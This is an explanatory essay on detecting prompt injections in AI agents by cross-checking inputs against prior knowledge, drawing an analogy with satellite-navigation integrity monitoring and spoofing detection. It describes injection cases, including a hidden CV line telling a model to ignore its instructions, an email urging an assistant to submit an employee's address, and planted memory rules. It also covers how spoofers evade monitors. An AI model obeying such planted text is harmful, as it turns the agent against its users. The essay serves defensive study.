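# Detecting injected instructions by checking an agent's inputs against what it already knows

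## What is an injected instruction, and what could an agent check it against?

An injected instruction is a command that a third party plants in a web page, an email or other content so that an AI agent will read it and act on it. Security researchers have called this attack prompt injection since 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that matters most for agents, in which the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system is likely to find it. One target was the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Text on that page could steer the assistant even when it was hidden from human visitors.

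Many defences examine the text itself for signs of an attack. An agent can also compare the text with what it knows from elsewhere, much as a careful satellite navigation receiver checks its signals. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast counterfeit satellite signals, so the receiver compares each signal with those of other satellites and with motion sensors that the forger does not control. Engineers call this integrity monitoring. To do the same with text, an agent needs other information that the attacker does not control.

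### How text reaches an agent

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A tool here is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file reader or a payment form.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with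 the whole of the previous one. A sentence that an attacker planted in the third page the agent opened is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth step, when the model requests the tool call that sends money, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space.

The model therefore receives the user's request and the attacker's sentence in what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls "a single continuous stream of tokens". Developers try to separate the sources with role tags, which mark each passage as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The model is meant to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

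Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal category of "instruction" to protect and only predicts the next token. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

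Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can affect a model's internal representation of its role more than the role tags do. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in one open-weight model. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged everything as the user's words. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

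### Commands, lies and mixtures of the two

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026) describes three parties to an injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. It locates the attack in a mismatch of authority, since the source has no right to direct the agent but its text does so anyway. On this view, an instruction's wording does not make it an injected one. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat that sentence as text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but should send the report if the user told it to do whatever the document asks.

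An attacker can also manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) uses the title phrase for manipulation through false or misleading information. The paper compares two versions of an airline-ticket page, both meant to get the agent to pay £100 for a ticket. In the first, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an injected instruction. In the second, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This version contains no instruction, but it is an attack by content if the promise is false.

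A filter that looks for commands will find one on the first page but not the second. The agent also can't refuse to let web pages influence it, because a user would want it to find an honest refund offer. Schlichtkrull argues that an agent must be open to persuasion to be useful, and that the wording of a claim generally doesn't reveal whether it is true. The agent needs outside evidence and some idea of who is making the claim. When they had neither, all 19 models in Schlichtkrull's tests relayed more than half of the misleading documents.

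In practice attackers mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It opens with a follow-up to "last Thursday's sync", lists ordinary personnel chores, and then claims that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. The command depends on claims about a meeting, an authorisation and a system, each of which the agent could in principle check. OpenAI is not optimistic about input filters here, and compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

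*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile content into six classes by the part of the agent's operation it targets.

| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A command in a web page's code, which the agent's software reads and human visitors never see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A page full of phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" |
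| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document store that the agent later searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that gets the agent to send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated financial report that sets off a cascade of automated selling |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert will approve |

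The classes overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven. For content injection, Franklin and colleagues cite Verma and Yadav, who hid instructions in the code of 280 web pages and altered models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. On X, Franklin made a stronger claim, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The two statements are compatible, since a proof of concept can be a single demonstration. For traps aimed at the human overseer, Franklin and colleagues rely mainly on an incident report about hidden text that made summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair steps.

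Two of the classes are difficult for any defence that relies on checking. Semantic manipulation can work without a false statement, because phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" are too vague to contradict. Cognitive-state traps target the agent's own records, which are among the things it would check against.

### Three ways to check a command

An instruction such as "Send the money to this account" is neither true nor false, so an agent can't check it directly against facts about the world. The agent has to check something related to the instruction, and there are three candidates.

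The facts test checks whether the claims around the instruction fit what the agent already knows. This prior knowledge is everything the agent has before it reads the input: facts from training, the user's task, stored records and expectations of how tools behave. The agent's world model is the part of its prior knowledge that predicts what it should observe next. For the personnel email, stored records might be enough. If the user's calendar shows no meeting last Thursday, the email's opening line is probably false, and its later claim of authorisation deserves less credit.

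In the sources test, the agent checks whether anyone else confirms the input's claims. This is a cross-check, a comparison of an input with a prediction or source that the input's author does not control. It works only if the two are independent, meaning that whatever corrupts the input does not also corrupt what it is compared with. A seller's page and the customer reviews further down it are under one person's control, so their agreement is no evidence that the claims are true. To check the personnel email independently, the agent could consult the company's own staff directory or contact the supposed sender at an address that did not come from the email.

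The task test checks whether the action that would follow fits what the user wanted, without checking the claims themselves. Of the three tests, only this one can handle the sentence about sending the completed report, because the facts are identical in both cases and only the user's request differs. Gong and Deng (2026) built a defence on this idea in *PlanGuard*. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. It lists the actions the request calls for, and the software compares each tool call the agent attempts with those actions. The attacker's text never reaches the planner, so it cannot influence the list of actions.

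Other kinds of prior knowledge lack that guarantee. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that plants a rule in the assistant's long-term memory. In a later session, the rule can return as trusted guidance, although it came from an untrusted document. An agent that checked an injected instruction against that rule would be comparing one piece of the attacker's text with another, so a stored record is useful for checking only to the extent that the attacker could not have written it.

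### A flight for £95

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest return flight from London to Lisbon on certain dates. The agent finds a page that lists the flight at £95, promises a full refund if the traveller cancels, and asks for payment by bank transfer to a private person's account.

The fare passes the facts test. The agent knows roughly what short European flights cost from its training, and £95 is within that range. A competent attacker would choose a plausible figure for that reason, since £9 might raise suspicion. The refund is harder to judge. Cheap fares often come without one, so the promise is mildly surprising, but it concerns what this seller will do in the future, which training data can't contain. The account is the most unusual detail, because the agent's world model predicts a card form at an airline checkout, not a transfer to an individual. Still, some small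 travel agencies do take bank transfers, so the request is unusual but doesn't contradict what the agent knows.

The agent can learn more from the sources test, but this takes more searching. It can look up the same flight on the airline's own site, which it should find through its own search and not through a link on the seller's page. It can also look for the seller in a company register. If the airline lists the flight at £140 with no refund, the seller's page conflicts with a source the seller does not control on both the price and the refund. A comparison site that also shows £95 would add little evidence if it copies its prices from the seller. Schlichtkrull accepts that an agent cannot investigate every claim and suggests prioritizing some, for example where the stakes are high. An irreversible payment seems to be such a case.

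The task test would catch many cruder attacks, but it is of limited help here. If the page had contained an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the mismatch would be obvious, because booking a flight doesn't require that. But a booking does involve a payment. Gong and Deng distinguish between attacks that make the agent call the wrong tool and attacks that make it call the right tool with altered details. The £95 page would be the second kind, with the payee as the altered detail. The user never mentioned an account, so a planner that sees only the user's request has no account to put in its plan, and a genuine airline's payment details would also have to come from an outside page. The task test can establish that a payment is due, and perhaps set a maximum amount, but the agent has to go back to its other sources to find out whether this is the right person to pay.

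Those sources may not settle it either. A small agency that has bought seats in bulk could honestly undercut the airline, offer a refund and ask for a bank transfer to its owner's account. If the agent turns the offer down, the user pays £45 more for the same flight.

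## How does a satellite-navigation receiver test its own inputs?

A satellite-navigation receiver can check its inputs more easily than the agent booking a flight to Lisbon can. The inputs are numbers, engineers know how large the ordinary errors in them are, and geometry determines how the numbers should relate to each other. The receiver can therefore calculate how unlikely a disagreement is, whereas the agent could only judge that a bank transfer looked odd.

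Receivers still sometimes fail to warn their users. *A survey of GNSS receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (2025) describes two ships that ran aground at the Israeli ports of Haifa and Ashdod in January 2024, after large GPS errors that their receivers did not report in time. Other errors come from counterfeit signals, an attack called spoofing. According to figures the survey cites from the aviation group OPSGROUP, up to 1,500 flights a day on average encountered GPS spoofing in the first nine months of 2024.

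### From ranges to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a signal that carries the time it was sent and the satellite's orbit. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, called the range. It uses the orbit to work out where the satellite was when it sent the signal. One range places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that position, and ranges from other satellites narrow this down to a point.

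A cheap quartz clock in the receiver can soon be wrong by a microsecond, which puts each measured distance off by about 300 metres. Engineers call these uncorrected distances pseudoranges. The clock error is the same for every satellite measured at the same moment, so the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates. It needs four satellites to solve for all four.

With exactly four satellites, the receiver can't check anything. Four equations in four unknowns generally have an exact solution even if one of the ranges is wrong by a kilometre, and that solution will be a false position. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can predict the fifth range from the position given by the other four. If the prediction fails, something is wrong, but the receiver can't tell which satellite is faulty, because dropping any one of the five leaves four ranges that fit a position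 exactly. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, therefore gives five satellites as the minimum for a warning and six as the minimum for finding the faulty satellite and continuing without it.

### Residuals and the alarm

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, is the standard way to use these extra satellites. It is autonomous because the receiver needs only the ranges it already has. Aviation wanted this because the early ground-control networks could not monitor every satellite all the time, and according to Navipedia a fault could go unnoticed for a few hours. The article puts the failure rate of GPS at roughly one in 10,000 per hour, while some flight operations tolerate a risk of only one in 10 million per hour. On those figures, the receiver can miss no more than about one failure in a thousand.

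The receiver first finds the position and clock error that best fit all the measured ranges. It uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, and gives more weight to satellites with more reliable signals. Each residual is the difference between a measured range and the range that the fitted position implies.

The receiver then combines the residuals into a single number, the test statistic. Usually it squares each residual, divides by the variance that ordinary noise would produce, and adds up the results. If nothing is wrong, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on how many more satellites there are than unknowns. Engineers choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and use the distribution to find the threshold that noise alone would exceed that often. The receiver raises an alarm when the sum is above the threshold.

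*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, illustrates the method with two instruments that measure the same unknown position along a line. Each instrument's random noise has a standard deviation of 1. If one reads 0 and the other reads 10, the least-squares estimate is their average, 5, which leaves residuals of -5 and 5. To test whether noise could explain these residuals, the receiver divides the difference between the readings, 10, by the standard deviation of that difference, the square root of 2, and gets 7.07. With noise alone, this number would follow the standard bell curve, so a value as large as 7 would almost never occur. At least one instrument is probably faulty, but the receiver can't tell which from these two readings alone.

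Subtracting one reading from the other cancels out the receiver's true position, so the receiver can test its inputs without knowing where it is.

A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Aviation standards limit false alarms as well as missed faults, because an alarm during an approach takes away the pilot's guidance. For the approaches that *Advanced RAIM* discusses, the international standard allows an 8-in-a-million chance of losing service, from all causes combined, in each 15-second period. The designers whose work the chapter follows assigned half of that to the receiver's own algorithm. A false-alarm rate of 4 in a million would put the threshold in the two-instrument example at about 4.6, well below the 7.07 that the receiver calculated.

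### Leaving out each satellite in turn

Residuals are errors in range, but a pilot needs to know about errors in position, which solution separation tests directly. The receiver computes a position fix from all the satellites, then recomputes it leaving out one satellite at a time. If one satellite is faulty, its error affects the full fix but not the fix that leaves it out, so a large distance between those fixes suggests that the omitted satellite is faulty.

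In the two-instrument example, the full estimate is 5. Without the first instrument it is 10, and without the second it is 0, so each reduced estimate lies 5 away from the full one. Noise alone would give that distance a standard deviation of 0.71, so the distance is again 7.07 standard deviations. With two instruments, the residual test and solution separation are the same test. With many satellites they can differ, because each reduced estimate has its own accuracy and threshold.

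The receiver now makes many comparisons, and each can raise a false alarm. One simple remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate equally among them, so with ten satellites each comparison gets a tenth. The receiver can also check for several faults at once by leaving out pairs of satellites or an entire constellation, the set of satellites run by one operator. This matters more now that receivers can use the European Galileo and Chinese BeiDou systems alongside GPS. Older RAIM assumed that only one satellite could be faulty at a time, but *Advanced RAIM* points out that this may not hold with up to thirty satellites in view.

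### How large an undetected error could be

A receiver can pass the test and still compute an inaccurate position, because a fault can be too small to reach the threshold. How far such a fault moves the position depends on which satellite has it. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a one-metre range error in one satellite might move the computed position by two metres, while the same error in another moves it by only half a metre. The worst case is a satellite whose errors move the position a lot but barely raise the test statistic.

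Receivers deal with this by calculating a protection level, a distance chosen so that the true position error exceeds it no more often than the permitted risk allows. The receiver can't measure its actual error without knowing its true position, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error the current operation can tolerate without a warning. If the protection level is larger, the receiver reports that it is unusable for that operation, even if its calculated position is correct.

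For a single possible fault, the main part of the calculation in *Advanced RAIM* is

prior chance of the fault × Q((protection level − threshold) / σ) = permitted risk

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fix that leaves out the suspect satellite, and Q is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds the value in brackets. Suppose a fault has a prior chance of 1 in 10,000, a separation threshold of 10 metres, a σ of 4 metres and a permitted risk of 1 in 10 million. Q must then be 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the protection level is 10 + 3.09 × 4, or about 22.4 metres. A real receiver adds up the risk from all the faults it monitors and from ordinary noise, then finds the protection level that keeps the total within the permitted risk.

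The table gives official requirements for several kinds of flight. Most of the figures come from Navipedia, and those for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach to a height of about 200 feet, come from *Advanced RAIM*.

| Operation | Permitted risk | Time allowed for a warning | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route flight, widest limit | 1 in 10 million per hour | 5 minutes | 7.4 km | None |
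| Non-precision approach | 1 in 10 million per hour | 10 seconds | 556 m | None |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 1 in 5 million per approach | 10 seconds | 40 m | 50 m |
| LPV-200 approach | 1 in 5 million per approach | 6 seconds | 40 m | 35 m |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 1 in 5 million per approach | 6 seconds | 40 m | 20 m |
| Category I precision approach | 1 in 5 million per approach | 6 seconds | 40 m | 10–15 m |

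If the 22.4-metre protection level is vertical, the receiver could guide an LPV-200 approach but not a type II approach. The protection level depends heavily on the prior chance of a fault. If that chance were 1 in 100, the same calculation would give about 27 metres. Engineers estimate these chances from the satellites' service history and the operators' commitments, but they have no comparable record for an attacker, who chooses when to strike.

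### When every satellite agrees on a false position

RAIM can detect only faults that make the ranges disagree. *Advanced RAIM* uses the term "wide fault" for a fault that affects many satellites in one constellation. In the worst case, the ranges still agree with one another but imply a position arbitrarily far from the true one. The chapter records two wide faults in GLONASS, the Russian system. In one, a series of clock adjustments left some satellites on one time reference and the rest on another. Aviation engineers treat wide faults that affect several constellations at once as too unlikely to matter.

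That is reasonable for random faults, but a spoofer can produce such a fault on purpose. To shift a receiver's computed position ten kilometres east, the spoofer changes each range by exactly as much as a real move of that distance and direction would. The least-squares fit shifts to the false position, and the residuals stay the same. In the example of the two instruments, suppose they read 0.3 and −0.2, a difference of 0.5 that noise easily explains. If an attacker adds 10 to both, they read 10.3 and 9.8, and the estimate moves from 0.05 to 10.05 while the difference stays at 0.5.

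Solution separation fails in the same way because leaving out any one satellite gives the same false position as using all of them. Adding satellites doesn't help if the spoofer forges all their signals. Their agreement is then not independent evidence, just as a matching fare on a comparison site doesn't confirm a seller's price if the site copied it from the seller.

A spoofer also has to take control without causing a visible jump. It can start with faint copies that match the genuine signals, raise their power until the receiver locks on to the copies, and then gradually shift the position. Cryptographic authentication makes signals harder to forge, but an attacker can still record and rebroadcast genuine ones. To detect a consistent forgery, a receiver needs a prediction that doesn't come from radio signals.

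### An independent prediction

Most modern aircraft already carry the necessary equipment. An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers, which sense changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which sense rotation. Starting from a known position and velocity, a computer adds up these changes to work out where the aircraft should be. A false radio signal can't alter the accelerometers' readings. But small sensor errors accumulate, so the predicted position drifts unless something corrects it.

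*Performance of Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) for Maritime Operations* (Mink, 2016) uses a simpler source of prediction, the fact that a ship floats at sea level. A model of the Earth's shape gives the height of the sea surface, which the receiver can compare with the height in its satellite fix. The expected height does not come from the satellites, so this comparison is an independent check, but only of height. A forged position that put the ship in the wrong shipping lane at the right height would pass.

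An inertial unit measures motion in all three dimensions. In *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017) assumed that during an attack every satellite measurement is false and only the inertial sensors are reliable. They combined satellite and inertial measurements with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next satellite measurement from its last estimate and the sensed motion. When the measurement arrives, the filter corrects its estimate part of the way towards it, with a larger correction the more precise the measurement is relative to the prediction.

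The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the innovation. To decide whether an innovation is suspiciously large, the monitor compares it with the uncertainty of both quantities:

normalised square = innovation² / (variance of the prediction + variance of the measurement)

The variances add only if the errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent of each other.

Suppose a vehicle's predicted position along a road is 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the satellite fix puts it at 112 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The innovation is 12 metres. The variances are 9 and 16, which add up to 25, so the normalised square is 144/25, or 5.76.

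Without an attack, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so noise alone pushes it above 6.63 in 1% of readings and above 3.84 in 5%. The receiver's designers choose the false-alarm rate in advance, and this fix would raise an alarm at a 5% rate but not at a 1% rate.

### Adding up small disagreements

A monitor can also combine evidence from successive readings, because two moderately surprising readings in a row are much less likely than one. If the next reading also has a normalised square of 5.76, the total is 11.52. This exceeds 9.21, the 1% threshold for the sum of two independent readings, so the pair fails at the 1% level even though each reading passes on its own.

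Tanıl and colleagues built their monitor on this running sum. At each satellite update, it adds the new normalised square to the sum and compares the sum with a threshold that rises with the number of measurements. A Kalman filter computes the innovations anyway, so the monitor adds little computation.

The sum can miss a forgery because the filter uses the same suspect readings to correct itself. In the road example, the filter gives the fix a weight of 9/25, so it moves its estimate from 100 metres to 104.3. Suppose the vehicle is standing still at 100 metres and the forged signal continues to put it at 112. The second innovation is then only 7.7 metres, because the prediction has moved towards the forged position. If sensor drift has meanwhile brought the prediction's standard deviation back to 3 metres, the second normalised square is 2.36 and the total is 8.12, which is below the 9.21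 threshold. A patient attacker can exploit the filter's self-correction by starting with a very small shift.

To do so, the attacker has to track the target's real movements, for example by laser from the ground, and add them to the false signal. An aircraft on approach moves in ways that nobody can predict exactly, because gusts push it about and the autopilot responds. The inertial sensors measure each movement, and the innovations grow if the forged signal doesn't include it. The forgery can also cause such movements. When a false altitude makes the autopilot correct the aircraft's height, the sensors measure that manoeuvre too.

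Tanıl and colleagues simulated an attack on a Boeing 747 on approach. The attacker knew the aircraft's error models and used the most damaging sequence of false signals. An attacker who could track the aircraft perfectly and without delay could cause a dangerous undetected error if the attack lasted long enough. But when the tracking error had a standard deviation above 4 millimetres, the risk of such an error stayed below 1 in a billion. The researchers consider such accurate tracking unrealistic with existing lasers, radar or cameras.

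Even a tiny error in the spoofer's estimate of the aircraft's position can matter, because the spoofer builds the forged signal around that estimate. The error varies each time, which adds noise to the receiver's measurements. The errors may average zero, so they don't push the position in any direction, but they make the innovations more scattered than they should be. This happens even at the start of an attack, before the spoofer has tried to move the aircraft.

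In 2024 the same laboratory, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, published a monitor designed to find this noise. It first converts the innovations from errors in range into errors in position along a chosen direction. A tracking error shifts all the forged ranges as a real change of position would, so the conversion concentrates the evidence and excludes much of the unrelated noise. The monitor then normalises, squares and adds as before. The result is the best available statistic for random tracking errors in that direction, by a likelihood-ratio argument, and the monitor can compute it without knowing how large the errors are.

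Accumulation works well against extra noise. In the road example, the innovation normally has a variance of 25. Suppose a spoofer's tracking error doubles that by adding another 25. A single reading then exceeds the 1% threshold only about 7% of the time, so a one-off test misses most attacks. But over 100 independent readings, the sum of normalised squares should be about 100 without an attack and about 200 with one. The 1% threshold for 100 readings is 136, and an attack would produce a sum below that less than 1% of the time.

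Real receivers can detect far smaller errors, because they also measure the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which is precise to centimetres or better. The 2024 monitor's designers simulated an airliner at 40,000 feet that received two satellite updates a second. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and gave the spoofer a tracking error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The spoofer stayed hidden for longer when its errors changed slowly, but even with correlation times of up to 40 seconds, the chance of missing the attack became negligible in less than a minute. An inertial unit of the grade used in cars performed almost as well as an expensive one.

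These figures come from simulations and calculations, though the group also reports a successful test on real satellite and inertial data. They depend on the target moving, because an attacker could survey a parked vehicle's position in advance and the resulting signal would probably contain much less tracking noise.

### After the alarm

An accumulated test raises an alarm only after the filter has used false measurements. The Illinois group regards this as a major limitation of its earlier monitor, because by then the filter is corrupted and the receiver has no clean estimate to return to. The filter also uses satellite fixes to estimate the biases of the inertial sensors, so false fixes can spoil the calibration of the sensors used to detect them. Similarly, if an agent has stored a planted rule in its memory, detecting the page that planted it would not remove the rule.

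The group's remedy is a second position estimate that the satellites can't influence. The receiver starts from a recent position and updates this estimate using only inertial measurements, which engineers call coasting. It compares the coasting position with the combined one. This is solution separation again, except that the receiver leaves out all the satellites at once. If the two positions diverge too far, the receiver raises an alarm and can continue with the coasting estimate, provided that estimate began before the attack.

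Coasting positions drift, so the threshold for this comparison has to rise with time, which makes the comparison best suited to sudden attacks. The group proposes also running the accumulated test, which works best against slow ones. The receiver starts a new coasting calculation at every satellite update and ends each after a fixed period, long enough for the accumulated test to reach the required detection rate. After an alarm, the receiver can go back to a solution from a period that ended without one and coast from there. This gives the aircraft a position to fly by, though its accuracy will decline until the receiver can safely use the satellites again.

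### Cross-checks that may be false as well

A phone can check its satellite fix against Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone masts, whose locations are known and whose signal strength roughly indicates their distance. Earlier extensions of RAIM used these signals but generally assumed they could be trusted. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2024) drops that assumption, because an attacker can set up rogue access points or replay genuine transmissions.

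The method computes a position from each of many small groups of sources. Eight satellites, for example, yield 163 groups of four or more, and the phone does the same separately with groups of at least three access points or masts. Motion sensors help to smooth the positions. The method then represents each position as a bell curve, wide if the estimate is uncertain and narrow if it is precise, and averages all the curves. The combined curve is high where many groups agree. If the satellite fix lies where the curve is low, the phone raises an alarm and can take the curve's peak as its best estimate of the true position.

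Liu and Papadimitratos tested this on a recorded walk of about 17 minutes through Kista Science City, a district of Stockholm. They simulated an attack by altering the recorded data rather than transmitting false signals. They gradually changed the ranges of two satellites until the computed position was 145 metres off, and added three rogue Wi-Fi access points. The method detected more than 90% of the spoofed readings at a 5% false-alarm rate, and did much better than a Kalman filter that compared the satellite data only with motion sensors.

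This attack left most of the satellites' signals untouched, so it was easier to detect than one that forges them all. In a coordinated attack, every false signal points to the same place. The method is then guaranteed to recover the true position only if the groups of honest sources outnumber those the attacker controls. If the attacker controls enough groups, the combined curve can peak at the false position, and the honest sources then look like the faulty ones.

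## How many false alarms does catching an attack cost?

On the recorded walk through Kista, the phone's detector caught more than 90% of the spoofed readings but also flagged 5% of the genuine ones. A detector that compares text with an agent's knowledge faces the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Whether a given balance between the two is acceptable depends largely on how rare attacks are and what happens after an alarm.

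### Two errors and a curve

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, note that a test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. If the hypothesis is "this input is harmless", the first error is a false alarm and the second is a missed attack. They compare the choice between these errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous a released criminal would be. An investigator can use mathematics to control the two risks, but has to decide how to balance them.

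They wanted a rule that would keep mistakes rare in the long run, and did not expect a test to settle whether any single hypothesis is true. If an agent flags the page with the £95 flight, the page has met the conditions of a rule that seldom flags honest pages, but this doesn't establish that the seller is a fraud.

Each threshold gives a detector one false-alarm rate and one detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It runs from a detector that never raises an alarm to one that flags everything. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates flagging too much with a rule that calls anything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer. Flagging inputs at random gives a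 straight diagonal line, since flagging 10% of all inputs catches 10% of the attacks and flags 10% of the harmless inputs. The further a detector's curve rises above that line, the better the detector.

### Why the best test needs a model of the attack

Suppose that booking pages ask for payment in four ways, with these invented frequencies:

| Payment requested | Harmless pages | Attack pages | Likelihood ratio |
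|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a private person | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Transfer to a company | 3% | 20% | 6.7 |
| Card form | 95% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Cheque by post | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under an attack divided by its probability without one. An agent that flags only transfers to private individuals catches 30% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it also flags transfers to companies, it catches 50% at a rate of 4%. Each row adds a straight segment to the ROC curve, whose slope is the row's likelihood ratio. Adding the rows from the highest ratio to the lowest therefore gives the highest curve that this information allows, which means the agent catches the most attacks possible at each false-alarm rate.

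This is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the likelihood-ratio test has the highest detection rate of all tests with the same false-alarm rate, provided that both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible observation.

The last row of the table shows why a model of normal inputs is not enough. Cheques by post are as rare on harmless pages as transfers to private people, so an agent that knew only what normal pages look like would have no reason to treat the two differently. If it flagged both, it would double its false-alarm rate to 2% without catching any more attacks. Checking inputs against prior knowledge generally has this weakness, because prior knowledge mostly describes what is normal.

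Axelsson likewise argues that setting a computer intrusion detector's threshold optimally requires knowing how the measured features are distributed both in normal operation and under attack. The designers of the 2024 navigation monitor could meet this requirement because they had a mathematical model of a spoofer's tracking errors. Nobody has a comparable model of what an attacker will write. Attackers who learned of the table above could also switch to card forms, and the 30% in its first row would fall.

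Neyman and Pearson had a method for hypotheses that leave some quantities open, such as "the page is an attack of some kind", which they called composite. Their likelihood principle compares how well the tested hypothesis fits the observation with how well the best-fitting admissible hypothesis does. This often works well, but the lemma's guarantee doesn't cover it, and someone still has to list the kinds of attack to consider.

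### When attacks are rare

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 inputs and 10 of them are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless inputs, which is about 100. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is

true alarms / all alarms = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Catching every attack would barely help, since only 10 of the 110 alarms would be real, a precision of 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

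The likelihood ratio explains the size of this effect. An attack is 90 times as likely as a harmless input to set off the detector, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, raising them from 1:999 to about 1:11. The ratio would have to be 999 for an alarm to make the odds even.

Psychologists call neglecting the starting odds the base-rate fallacy. The journal version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small computer site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches both would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these frequencies instead of measuring them. The rate of 1 attack in 1,000 inputs is also an assumption,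 and the true rate is presumably lower for an agent that reads a company's internal files than for one that browses the open web.

A single agent task can also involve many inputs, and one false alarm may be enough to stop it. If a task requires 30 harmless tool outputs and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, assuming the errors are independent. With 300 outputs, it is 95%. To stop only 1% of the 30-output tasks, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,000 per output.

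### What injection detectors achieve

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify prompts as harmless or injected. On a test set in which about half the prompts were attacks, it reached an F1 score of 0.988 (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect). They then used its error rates to calculate what its precision would be if attacks were rarer. It would be 0.893 with one attack in every 10 prompts, 0.431 with one in 100, and 0.070 with one in 1,000.

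These figures hold only if the harmless prompts resemble those in the test set. Shire and Kim also collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, chosen because they mention security, system prompts or similar topics, and the same detector flagged 31% of them. A simpler detector that counts words had trouble with a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Words that are common in attacks are also common in discussions of attacks, so they are weaker evidence of an attack than the training data suggests.

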